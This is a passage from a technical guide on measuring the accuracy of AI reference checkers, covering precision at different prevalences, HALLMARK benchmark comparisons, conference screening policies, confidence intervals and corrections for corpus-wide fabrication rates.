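| Cited works in other languages | 40 | 90 | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Cited works from the last six months | 47 | 180 | 63.4% | 90.0% |

A test on the first stratum alone would give an accuracy of 97.4%. In the other four, the verifier is less accurate than approving every reference would be, almost entirely because of false alarms. It still catches at least 80% of the faults in each, so it could be worth using on theses if someone has time to check the flags. The average accuracy over all five strata is 82.2%, but that figure is unlikely to apply to any real collection. A thesis office and a humanities journal should each look at their own row, or weight the rows by the share of each kind of reference they receive.

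Few developers will be able to fill every stratum. *Spectrum bias* (2008), written for family doctors, advises investigators who can't cover all relevant subgroups to state the mix of cases in their sample. A biomedical journal could make good use of a verifier tested only on English-language PLOS articles, as long as the developer reports the result as a false-positive rate for that kind of article and not as the verifier's general accuracy.

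## Detection rate, false-positive rate and the share of flags that are right

A reviewer wants to know how likely a flag is to be right, which is called its precision. The precision measured on a test set rarely applies in use, because a much larger share of references are faulty in test sets than in real papers. The detection rate and false-positive rate don't depend on that share, so an evaluator can measure both on a test set and then calculate the precision for any collection of similar references, given the share that are faulty.

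### From two rates to precision

With p, d and f again standing for prevalence, detection rate and false-positive rate, right flags make up p × d of all references and wrong flags make up (1 − p) × f. Precision is the right flags divided by all flags, which is Bayes' rule applied to a flag:

precision = p × d ÷ [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

On HALLMARK, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of faulty references and wrongly flagged 5.0% of sound ones. At those rates, if 2% of 1,000 references were faulty, it would flag about 9.5 of the 20 faulty ones and 49 of the 980 sound ones. Its precision would be 9.5 ÷ 58.5, or about 16%. The table repeats the calculation for two other models and two other shares of faulty references.

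| Verifier | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision at 0.4% | At 2% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 3.7% | 16.3% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 2.2% | 10.4% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 35.7% |

The lowest prevalence is close to Zhao and colleagues' estimate for arXiv in 2025. The highest might occur in a queue of references that an earlier check failed to confirm. A Sonnet 4.6 flag is probably right in that queue but almost certainly wrong on an ordinary arXiv paper.

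Dividing right flags by wrong flags separates the verifier from the collection:

right flags ÷ wrong flags = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [d ÷ f]

The second factor, which medical researchers call the positive likelihood ratio, is 9.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.6 and 1.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Prevalence affects only the first factor, so the three models rank in the same order in every column of the table. At 2% prevalence the first factor is 1/49, so d must be 49 times f for half the flags to be right. This is also the threshold for beating a program that approves everything.

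When the detection rate is close to the false-positive rate, a flag carries almost no information. Kim and colleagues tested four small Qwen3 models that flagged more than 95% of all references. Their detection rates are high, but their precision is about the same as the prevalence, so a reviewer would do as well picking references at random.

Very large audits need a much lower false-positive rate. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), Maxim Topaz, who led the biomedical audit described earlier, says false alarms were the hardest technical problem. On the audit's 97.1 million references, a checker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have raised about 97,000 false alarms, or 24 for every fabrication found. Topaz's team used several stages of checking, including a language model and human validation, and he puts the final accuracy at 91%. That figure is probably the share of sampled flags that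 people confirmed. It can't be the accuracy over all references, because that would mean nearly nine million errors.

### HALLMARK's main comparison

Kim and colleagues rank 13 verifiers (a simple DOI check and 12 language models without tools) on 1,119 references. The rows below are sorted by precision at 2% prevalence. The figures for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 come from the September run, and the rest come from the May run.

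| Verifier | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% | F1 | MCC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% | 0.627 | 0.473 | 0.297 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% | 0.890 | 0.755 | 0.052 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10.4% | 0.893 | 0.760 | 0.041 |
| DOI check | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9.4% | 0.347 | 0.253 | 0.082 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 10.0% | 9.3% | 0.631 | 0.429 | 0.265 |
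| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.4% | 14.6% | 7.9% | 0.707 | 0.476 | 0.176 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 6.4% | 0.783 | 0.538 | 0.202 |
| Mistral Large | 71.6% | 25.0% | 5.5% | 0.742 | 0.465 | 0.229 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% | 0.766 | 0.442 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.0% | 53.3% | 3.2% | 0.744 | 0.358 | 0.279 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.0% | 55.1% | 3.1% | 0.740 | 0.342 | 0.286 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 62.3% | 2.9% | 0.739 | 0.324 | 0.238 |
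| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.316 |

The two rates alone are enough to rule out seven of the 13. GPT-5.4, Mistral Large, GPT-5.1, both Qwen3 models and both DeepSeek models all catch fewer faults than Sonnet 4.6 and wrongly flag more sound references. Choosing among the other six means trading one rate against the other, because each one with a lower false-positive rate also catches fewer faults. The DOI check has the lowest false-positive rate but only middling precision, because it catches so few faults.

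Most of the models caught nearly all the easy fakes, such as placeholder author names. Near-miss titles and swapped author lists were the hardest for almost every model, so a high overall detection rate can hide poor results on these errors.

These precisions are approximate. On HALLMARK's other public split, Opus 4.7's false-positive rate was 20.5%, which would lower its precision at 2% prevalence from 10.7% to about 8%. Changing the prompt or tools can shift the rates even further, as described earlier. On these figures, the tools that share an origin with the benchmark would have higher precision, at 25% for bibtex-updater and 35% for its cascade with Sonnet 4.6, but most of their flags would still be wrong.

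### Why F1 and accuracy move with the mix

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four outcome counts. Calibration error, in the table's last column, is the average gap between a verifier's stated confidence and how often it is right at that confidence.

Accuracy equals p × d + (1 − p) × (1 − f), an average weighted by p, the share of items that are faulty. F1 also depends on p because it is calculated from precision. In HALLMARK's main test, 54% of items are faulty. The next table shows recalculated results for three of the verifiers on a collection in which 2% of items are faulty, assuming that d and f stay the same.

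| Verifier | Accuracy, 54% faulty | Accuracy, 2% faulty | F1, 54% faulty | F1, 2% faulty | MCC, 54% faulty | MCC, 2% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 94% | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 84% | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63% | 31% | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Program that flags everything | 54% | 2% | 0.70 | 0.04 | – | – |

In the benchmark's mix, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest F1 of the three models, below even a program that flags everything, but it has the highest F1 when 2% of items are faulty. The models' order by MCC is the same in both cases, but all three MCC values fall by more than 40% at the 2% rate. Kim and colleagues found that MCC changed by at most 0.03 between their two public splits, but more than half of each split is faulty, so this doesn't show that MCC is stable in general.

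Stated confidence has the same problem. Kim and colleagues treat a calibration error below 0.05 as excellent, and only Sonnet 4.6 meets that standard. Suppose a verifier is perfectly calibrated on HALLMARK, so that 90% of the references it rates "90% likely to be faulty" are faulty. In a collection where only 2% of references are faulty, Bayes' rule lowers that share to about 13%, so a chair who read "90%" as the chance that an author had cited a fake would greatly overestimate it.

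### Five tools on 104 references

HALLMARK's main table covers mostly bare language models. Badalova and Mayr ran five complete reference checkers, which anyone can download, on 104 references. The rates below are calculated from the counts given earlier.

| Tool | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 47% | 3.8% |
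| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | 48% | 3.8% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% | 51% | 4.3% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% | 31% | 1.9% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | 47% | 3.8% |

RefChecker catches nearly twice as many faults as HalluCiteChecker but also raises nearly twice as many false alarms. The ratio of detection rate to false-positive rate (d ÷ f) is about 1.9 for both, so their flags are equally likely to be right. The choice between them depends on how much checking the user has time to do.

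This small test can't reliably rank the tools because one faulty reference changes a detection rate by three percentage points, and 26 of the 33 faulty references come from a single document. Badalova and Mayr also don't state which outputs they counted as flags, which matters for RefChecker because it reports errors, warnings and hallucination assessments separately. If they counted warnings as flags, the 51% would overstate how often the tool reports a source as invented.

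### Screening at conferences

ICLR ran its checker on submissions to the 2026 conference, 19,525 of which were valid. The chairs describe its false-positive rate as "significant" but give no figure. Area chairs examined the flagged references first, and the program chairs then checked all of them again by hand, so at least three people reviewed each flagged paper. Authors could appeal a rejection.

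ACL screened the final versions of papers accepted for its 2026 conference for citations to works that don't exist. Program chairs and senior area chairs checked every flagged citation, and the conference rejected more than 100 papers. ACL didn't report how many flags the chairs dismissed, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the flags were right.

In a smaller scan published by the vendor GPTZero, its tool flagged 90 of 300 ICLR 2026 submissions as having at least one citation that appeared not to exist. People confirmed the problem in 50, a per-paper precision of 56%. If the other 250 papers had no such citations, the tool wrongly flagged 40 of them, or 16%. Assuming 40 references per paper and independent errors, the false-positive rate per reference would be only about 0.4%. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, GPTZero's false-positive rate was 17% on one set and 47% on the other.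 Different definitions of an error could explain much of the gap, since the scan looked for works that don't exist and Shi and colleagues counted any wrong field.

The 50 papers from GPTZero's scan are 17% of the 300 it sampled, whereas Li and colleagues collected confirmed fabrications from 647 ICLR submissions, about 3% of the total. GPTZero doesn't say how it chose its sample, so its result is a poor guide to the whole conference.

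Later policies keep the human check but raise the penalty. EMNLP 2026, a large conference on language processing, arranged for GPTZero to screen every reference in every submission. EACL, the European counterpart of ACL, has adopted the same system for 2027. Senior committee members examine each flag. A paper with even one "unverifiable" reference may be rejected, and its authors may be barred from that year's conference and the next. Taken literally, "unverifiable" also covers a real workshop paper that no database lists, so authors depend on the committee to recognise such cases.

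Other conferences have published rules without announcing a screening system. NeurIPS's 2026 handbook treats hallucinated citations as a violation of the conference's code of conduct. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* warns that a substantial falsehood produced by a language model might lead to rejection, but doesn't describe an automated check. ICLR will announce its 2027 decisions on 9 December 2026, so results from that round are not yet available.

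### Choosing an operating point by cost

A verifier's operating point is its pair of detection and false-positive rates. Users choose an operating point when they pick a tool, and some tools also let them set how confident the tool must be before it flags anything. Confidence is useful only if it tends to be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. When Kim and colleagues set aside the least confident tenth of Sonnet 4.6's verdicts, its false-positive rate on the rest fell to 11.9%. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate fell only from 70.2% to 69.9%. Someone still has to check the references set aside or accept them unchecked.

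Choosing well requires four estimates: the cost M of a missed fault, the cost R of reviewing one flag, the cost A of a false accusation, and the share e of wrong flags that reviewers mistakenly confirm. The expected cost per reference is:

cost = p × (1 − d) × M + [p × d + (1 − p) × f] × R + (1 − p) × f × e × A

Suppose a review takes six minutes (0.1 hours), a false accusation takes up 40 hours of an author's time, and reviewers confirm 1% of wrong flags. These values are invented, and the time lost to a miss is the hardest to estimate. If 30 readers each spend ten minutes looking for a work that doesn't exist, they lose five hours in total. The table shows the total hours spent for 1,000 references at 2% prevalence.

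| Verifier | Miss costs 2 hours | Miss costs 5 hours | Miss costs 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **40** | 100 | 400 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46 | **78** | 235 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 84 | 89 | **114** |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 349 | 355 | 381 |

The best choice changes from no verifier to Gemini 2.5 Pro and then to Sonnet 4.6 as misses become more serious. Kim and colleagues suggest DeepSeek-V3.2 as one option for users who most want to avoid misses. That made sense with the May figures, when Sonnet 4.6 caught only 78.1% of faults. With the September figures, DeepSeek-V3.2 is worse than Sonnet 4.6 however serious a miss is, though it may still suit someone who needs an open-weight model.

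To compare two verifiers directly, a user can work out how many extra false alarms come with each extra catch:

extra false alarms per extra catch = (1 − p) × (difference in f) ÷ [p × (difference in d)]

Moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Sonnet 4.6 adds about 63 false alarms per extra catch at 0.4% prevalence, 12 at 2% and 0.6 at 30%. The example counts each false alarm as half an hour lost, which includes the review and the small risk of a false accusation. At 2% prevalence, the move is therefore worthwhile if a miss counts as more than about 6.3 hours lost.

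Another way to reduce false alarms is to act only when two verifiers both flag a reference. If Sonnet 4.6 and bibtex-updater made unrelated mistakes, requiring both flags would raise precision at 2% prevalence to about 65%, while the detection rate would fall to 75%. But both tend to have trouble with obscure papers. If Sonnet 4.6 also flagged every sound reference that bibtex-updater wrongly flagged, precision would be only about 23% at the same detection rate. The evaluator has to measure the pair together, because the separate rates don't show how much the two verifiers' mistakes overlap.

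### When many false alarms are worth it

Authors checking their own manuscript can tolerate many false alarms, because they usually have the cited papers at hand and nobody is accused if a flag is wrong. At RefChecker's rate in the small test, an author with 40 sound references would have about 20 flags to check. At two minutes each, that would take 40 minutes, which is worthwhile when one invented reference could get the paper rejected and its authors barred for two years. A high detection rate is also worth having for a queue in which a third of the references are known to be faulty, because few of the flags will be wrong.

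For a conference, the limit is often the number of flags that people can check. If ICLR's 19,525 submissions had 40 references each and 2% of those references were faulty, Gemini 2.5 Pro would raise about 46,000 flags, of which 7,400 would be right. Sonnet 4.6 would raise about 138,000. If reviewers had time to check only 46,000 of Sonnet's flags, picked at random, they would find about 4,800 faulty references, fewer than with Gemini, even though Sonnet detects twice as many overall. Once there are more flags than reviewers can check, the number of faults found is the number of flags checked multiplied by the precision, so a higher detection rate helps only if it comes with higher precision. Reviewers who dismiss nine flags out of ten may also check the tenth less carefully, so e could rise as precision falls.

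False alarms waste far more time when rejection is automatic. With no reviewers, e is 100% and every wrong flag wastes the full 40 hours. For 1,000 references, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 49 wrong flags would waste 1,960 hours and prevent fewer than ten misses. Using it would be better than having no verifier only if each miss lost more than 200 hours.

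## Sample sizes, confidence intervals and correcting a corpus-wide error rate

Evaluators measure detection and false-positive rates on a limited number of items, so another sample would give somewhat different figures. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If evaluators repeated a test many times with fresh samples and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

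### How many items a claim needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a standard formula for yes-or-no results, which gives this margin on each side of the measured rate:

margin = 1.96 × √[rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of items]

Solving for the number of items shows how large a test has to be:

number of items = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin²

| Claim | Items needed |
|---|---|
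| Detection rate of 90%, within 10 points | 35 faulty |
| Detection rate of 90%, within 5 points | about 140 faulty |
| Detection rate of 90%, within 2 points | about 860 faulty |
| False-positive rate of 5%, within 1 point | about 1,800 sound |
| False-positive rate of 1%, within half a point | about 1,500 sound |

Halving the margin takes four times as many items. The false-positive rate needs the tighter margin because small changes in it strongly affect precision. At 2% prevalence and a detection rate of 90%, precision is 79% if the false-positive rate is 0.5% but only 55% if it is 1.5%.

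If 2% of references are faulty, an evaluator has to label about 7,000 of them to find 140 natural faults, so part of the test will usually need injected errors.

### Exact intervals for small counts

The formula is unreliable when counts are small or the rate is close to 0% or 100%. For a verifier that catches 18 of 20 faulty references, the formula gives an interval of 77% to 103%.

An exact interval, which most statistics packages list as Clopper–Pearson, avoids this by using the probability of each count directly. The lower limit is the detection rate at which a verifier would catch 18 or more of 20 only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which it would catch 18 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The interval here is 68% to 99%.

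When a verifier catches all n faulty items, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit has a simple form:

lower limit = 0.025^(1/n)

The lower limit for the detection rate is 29% when a verifier catches three out of three errors and 48% when it catches five out of five, the bounds quoted earlier for the PLOS papers. Even 20 out of 20 only shows that the detection rate is probably above 83%. If a verifier raises no false alarms on n sound items, the upper limit for its false-positive rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). An evaluator needs 368 sound items with no false alarms to put that limit below 1%.

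Readers can also calculate exact confidence intervals from published counts. In Badalova and Mayr's test, RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 faulty references, so the interval for its detection rate is 84% to 99.9%.

### References from one paper are not independent

All these calculations assume that items are independent, but faults cluster within papers, often because one author compiled the whole list, perhaps with one chatbot. False alarms cluster too, since a single parsing error or poorly indexed subject can affect half a reference list.

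The biomedical audit led by Maxim Topaz found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, and CIDRAP reports that 246 of those papers had at least three. If the same number of fabrications had been spread at random across 2.5 million papers, only about three papers would have had more than one, and almost certainly none would have had three.

The usual adjustment depends on the within-paper correlation, ρ, which is 0 if one reference's result doesn't help predict the others in its paper, and 1 if all the references in a paper get the same result.

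effective number = number of references ÷ [1 + (references per paper − 1) × ρ]

Take 1,212 references from 24 papers, or about 50 per paper.

| Within-paper correlation | Effective number of references |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,212 |
| 0.01 | about 810 |
| 0.05 | about 350 |
| 0.2 | about 110 |
| 1 | 24 |

With an illustrative correlation of 0.05, the margin of error on a 5% false-positive rate grows from 1.2 to 2.3 percentage points. Evaluators should estimate the correlation from their own data. Effects of this size can occur in real tests. On a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

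Spreading the sample over more papers makes it much more informative. At the same correlation, 1,200 references from 100 papers carry as much information as about 770 independent references, more than twice as much as 1,200 references from 24 papers.

### Resampling by paper

Evaluators can resample whole papers to get a confidence interval without estimating the correlation. A program draws 24 papers at random from the original 24, allowing repeats, and calculates the error rate across all their references. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls resampling whole groups the standard remedy for clustered data and applies it to rephrased versions of the same question.

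Miller considers resampling unnecessary for a simple average because a formula already gives the clustered standard error. Resampling is more useful for precision, F1 and other figures that combine several counts. It doesn't work if the sample contains no errors, since every resample will also contain none and the interval will have zero width. An exact interval based on the effective sample size is safer in that case. With only a couple of dozen papers, resampled intervals also tend to be somewhat too narrow.

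Running a verifier repeatedly on the same references reduces only the variance caused by randomness in its answers. In an example by Miller with questions of evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers could cut it by more than two-thirds. Counting the repeated answers as separate references would make the confidence interval too narrow.

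### Comparing two verifiers on the same items

When two verifiers check the same items, the evaluator should compare them item by item. Suppose both check 140 faulty references.

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 118 | 8 |
| A misses | 1 | 13 |

A's detection rate is 90% and B's is 85%. Treating the two rates as separate experiments gives a difference of 5 points with a margin of 7.7, so B could easily be the better verifier. But the 131 references on which they had the same result say nothing about which one is better. Using only the nine on which they differed gives a margin of 4.1 points:

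margin = 1.96 × √[8 + 1 − (8 − 1)² ÷ 140] ÷ 140

An exact test leads to the same conclusion. If the verifiers were equally good, each of the nine would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split of 8 to 1 or wider would occur about 4% of the time.

This comparison requires the verdicts on every item, which is another reason to publish them. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that takes a table of per-item results and returns confidence intervals and significance tests. If the references come from whole papers, the evaluator can resample the papers, keeping both verifiers' verdicts on each reference together.

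### Deriving the Rogan–Gladen estimator

The next problem is estimating how many references in a whole corpus are faulty. For a verifier that never abstains, the flagged share is one minus the verification rate. The earlier formula therefore gives, with p for prevalence, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate:

flagged share = f + p × (d − f)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

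p = (flagged share − f) ÷ (d − f)

Written with sensitivity (d) and specificity (1 − f), this is:

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a verifier with a sensitivity of 0.92 flags 6% of a corpus.

| Specificity | Estimated share of faulty references |
|---|---|
| 0.96 | 2.3% |
| 0.95 | 1.1% |
| 0.94 | 0% |
| 0.93 | −1.2% |

Raising the assumed specificity by one percentage point doubles the estimate, and lowering it by one point reduces the estimate to zero. A negative estimate means the assumed false-positive rate is too high for this corpus, or that chance played a part. Sensitivity matters much less here. Lowering it to 0.80 while keeping specificity at 0.95 raises the estimate only from 1.1% to 1.3%.

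### An interval for the corrected rate

The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from labelled items. Lee and colleagues give an interval that allows for this, using a method that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014. Their positive result is a correct answer, so their sensitivity is the specificity used here, their specificity is the detection rate, and their target is 1 − p. Converted to the convention used here, the margin is:

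margin = 1.96 × √[F(1 − F) ÷ n + p² × d(1 − d) ÷ m₁ + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f) ÷ m₀] ÷ (d − f)

F is the flagged share of the n references in the corpus, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of faulty and sound labelled items. Before calculating anything, the method adds one right and one wrong verdict to each labelled group, and about two flagged and two unflagged references to the corpus. This makes the interval more reliable when counts are small. It also shifts the centre of the interval from p to:

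p + 7.68 × [p × d(1 − d) ÷ m₁ − (1 − p) × f(1 − f) ÷ m₀]

Limits below 0% or above 100% are cut off at those values.

Suppose the corpus has 100,000 references, and the verifier caught 184 of 200 items labelled faulty and passed 950 of 1,000 labelled sound. The confidence interval for the 1.1% estimate is then 0% to 2.6%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the sample of 1,000 sound items. With 10,000 sound items and the same rates, the interval would be 0.6% to 1.7%.

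Lee and colleagues also derive the best way to divide a fixed number of labels between sound and faulty items. In this example, the best split is about 12 sound items for every faulty one. The formula assumes that references are independent, so if the sound items come from a few long reference lists, m₀ should be their effective number.

### Prediction-powered inference and plain hand labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the flagged share in another way. People label a random sample of the corpus, and the auditor subtracts the verifier's average error in that sample:

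p = flagged share of the corpus − (flagged share of the sample − faulty share of the sample)

Suppose a verifier flags 6.00% of the references in a corpus. People label a sample of 1,200 and find 14 faulty (1.17%), while the verifier flagged 75 of the same 1,200 (6.25%). Subtracting the verifier's excess in the sample from its corpus-wide rate gives an estimated error rate of 6.00% − (6.25% − 1.17%) = 0.92%.

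A refined version, PPI++, starts from the faulty share of the sample and adjusts it only as far as the verifier's flags justify:

p = faulty share of the sample + λ × (flagged share of the corpus − flagged share of the sample)

The weight λ is the value that minimizes the margin. Here it is about 0.18, because most flags are wrong, so the estimate is 1.17% + 0.18 × (6.00% − 6.25%) = 1.12%.

The approximate margins below assume a true rate of 1.1%, the same verifier and 1,200 hand labels.

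| Method | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, with 200 faulty and 1,000 sound items | 1.54 |
| PPI | 1.25 |
| Hand labels alone, ignoring the verifier | 0.60 |
| PPI++ | 0.56 |

When faults are this rare, an auditor who can label 1,200 references from the corpus does better using those labels alone than combining them with a verifier that has a 5% false-positive rate through either of the first two corrections. Even PPI++ gains very little over the labels alone. The ranking of the three corrections agrees with *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, which proves that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen when the labels are a random sample. In its tests on human preferences between chatbot answers, 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen.

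The verifier's scores can be more useful for choosing which references to label than for correcting the estimate afterwards. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) divided items into ten groups by an AI judge's score, sampled each group in proportion to its size and weighted the human results. Using the scores to correct the resulting estimate reduced the mean squared error by at most a further 5.27% in the main comparisons. Labelling a larger share of some groups than others sometimes helped more, but it could make the estimate less accurate when the judge was confident and people's answers varied.

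For references, this suggests labelling a larger share of the flagged ones, then reweighting the results to correct for the oversampling. In the example, splitting the 1,200 labels evenly between flagged and unflagged references would in theory roughly halve the margin of error. But the 600 unflagged references would probably contain no more than one or two faults, so the auditor should use an exact interval for that group. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies the same principle to harmful posts, using a risk score to choose which posts to label but never as the label itself.

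One important advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that the labelled items can have a different prevalence from the corpus. Suppose an auditor takes labels from a benchmark where 54% of references are faulty. At the rates in the example, the verifier would flag 52% of the benchmark, which is two points too low, so PPI would add two points to the 6% and estimate 8%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 1.1%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

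This advantage depends on the verifier having the same two error rates on the benchmark as in the corpus. As earlier sections showed, false-positive rates can differ severalfold between collections, and in this example a difference of one percentage point is enough to wipe out the estimate. Labels from the corpus itself are therefore better whenever an auditor can get them.

### When a shared correction misleads

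A verifier's error rates can differ between corpora, so using rates measured on one to correct the other can distort a comparison. Suppose 1% of references are faulty at each of two conferences, but the verifier's false-positive rate is 5% at the first and 7% at the second, where the references include more unindexed workshop papers. The verifier flags 5.9% and 7.9% of references. Correcting both with the 5% rate gives estimates of 1.0% and 3.3%, so the second conference appears to have about three times as many faults even though the true rates are equal. The gap between real conferences can be much wider, as the HALLMARK results for ICML and CVPR showed.

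*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this mistake can reverse a comparison. Two AI judges marked biology answers from two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the Rogan–Gladen estimates with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 points behind with the other. Neither interval included zero. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

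Fiedler recommends reporting J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) for each system being compared. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, so a low value magnifies every error. Two systems should not share a correction if their J values clearly differ, but a shared correction can mislead even without a clear difference. On mathematics questions, where the models were nearly tied, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma behind by 5.7 to 8.9 points.

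PPI++ with separate labels for each model did best overall, but it overestimated Gemma's lead in biology, putting it at about 14 points. An auditor comparing conferences should likewise label a sample from each one, even though this doubles the work.

### Two audits of the published literature

The two largest audits of fabricated references handle false alarms differently. Zhao and colleagues subtract the pre-ChatGPT share of unmatched titles from the later share. This is the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, with the pre-ChatGPT share in place of f. They estimate 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 across arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, assuming the trends up to August continued. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of their August total.

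The audit led by Topaz begins with each reference's identifier. Software retrieved the record for that identifier and compared it with the cited details. If they didn't match, it searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the title. The team counted a work found under another identifier as a reference error and a work found nowhere as a fabrication. If the reported precision of 91% comes from 500 hand-checked flags, the interval is roughly 88% to 93%, so about 3,570 to 3,780 of the 4,046 are real fabrications. (Retraction Watch gives the total as 4,406, probably because two digits were swapped.)

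Two estimates of the share of references in biomedical papers that are fabricated differ by a factor of about 20. The Topaz audit reports monthly rates as fabricated citations per 10,000 papers, according to Columbia Nursing. The rate was 51.3 at the end of 2025, and the average paper had about 39 references that the team could check, so about 0.013% of checked references were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues put the figure for PubMed Central at 0.27% in August 2025.

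Sampling error can't explain this gap, because both audits covered millions of references. A likelier cause is that the Topaz audit excluded references without an identifier, which made up 23% of the 125.6 million according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). An invented work has no identifier of its own, so fabrications are probably much more common among the excluded references. The audit also has the verification bias described earlier, so nobody knows how many fabrications it missed among the references it included.

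Zhao and colleagues include references without identifiers, but their estimate is sensitive to their assumption that their software's error rate is constant. If the share of real works that the software fails to match has risen by 0.1 percentage points since 2022, their estimate for PubMed Central falls from 0.27% to 0.17%. Their method also misses real titles with invented authors or other wrong details, and it estimates only a total, so it can't identify which references are fabricated.

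Both estimates could be roughly right about the references they cover. If 0.27% of all references are fabricated but only 0.013% of those with an identifier are, then about 1.1% of the 23% without an identifier must be fabricated. A small study could test this. A careful hand search for 1,000 references without an identifier, each drawn from a different recent paper, should find about 11 fabrications. If it found none, the higher estimate would be very hard to defend.

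## When no database holds the answer: claims, errors in papers and reproduced results

Finding the cited work settles most arguments about a reference, but no similar lookup can show whether a trial supports the sentence that cites it, or whether a proof has a gap. Experts have to supply those labels, and they can never be sure they have listed every error in a paper. When a verifier flags something that isn't on their list, it may be wrong, or it may have found an error nobody had noticed.

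Suppose experts have listed 4 errors in a paper, and an AI reviewer raises 10 points, 3 of which match the list. Its precision appears to be 30%. If someone then checks the other 7 points and confirms that 4 are real errors, precision rises to 70%. The detection rate also rises, from 3 of 4 to 7 of 8, but the new figure is probably too high. The 4 new errors are on the list only because this reviewer found them, and nobody has looked for errors that both the reviewer and the experts missed.

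The false-positive rate is also hard to calculate for papers, because it is the share of sound items that are wrongly flagged, and a paper doesn't contain a fixed number of sound statements. Studies of AI reviewers therefore usually report the share of flags that are false, which is one minus the precision. Some studies call this the false-positive rate, but it isn't comparable with the false-positive rates in earlier sections.

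### Whether a source supports the claim

Citations in running text are the easiest case because each one is a separate pair, a sentence and the passage it cites. Once people have labelled enough of these pairs, an evaluator can measure both error rates.

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five verifiers on the same cited answers. Four open-weight models had written the answers, with and without the literature-review systems OpenScholar and PaperQA2. The most lenient verifier judged about 3% of the citations unsupported, and the strictest judged up to 18%. The table shows how the five verifiers did on 208 human-labelled pairs from the SciFact dataset.

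| Verifier | Unsupported claims flagged | Supported claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's own judge | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% |
| RAGAS | 96% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 75% |

Goo and colleagues conclude that much of the rise from 3% to 18% consists of false alarms. That is plausible, but the table can't be used to correct the rates, so the true share of unsupported citations in these answers remains unknown. DeBERTa-NLI wrongly flags 75% of supported claims in SciFact. If that rate carried over, it would have flagged at least 75% of the citations in the answers, but it flagged at most 18%. Similarly, AttrScore-3B wrongly flags 10% of supported claims in SciFact but flagged 3% of the citations. The Rogan–Gladen estimate of the true share would be negative for both. One possible reason is that a model writing from a passage stays closer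 to its wording than the SciFact claims do.

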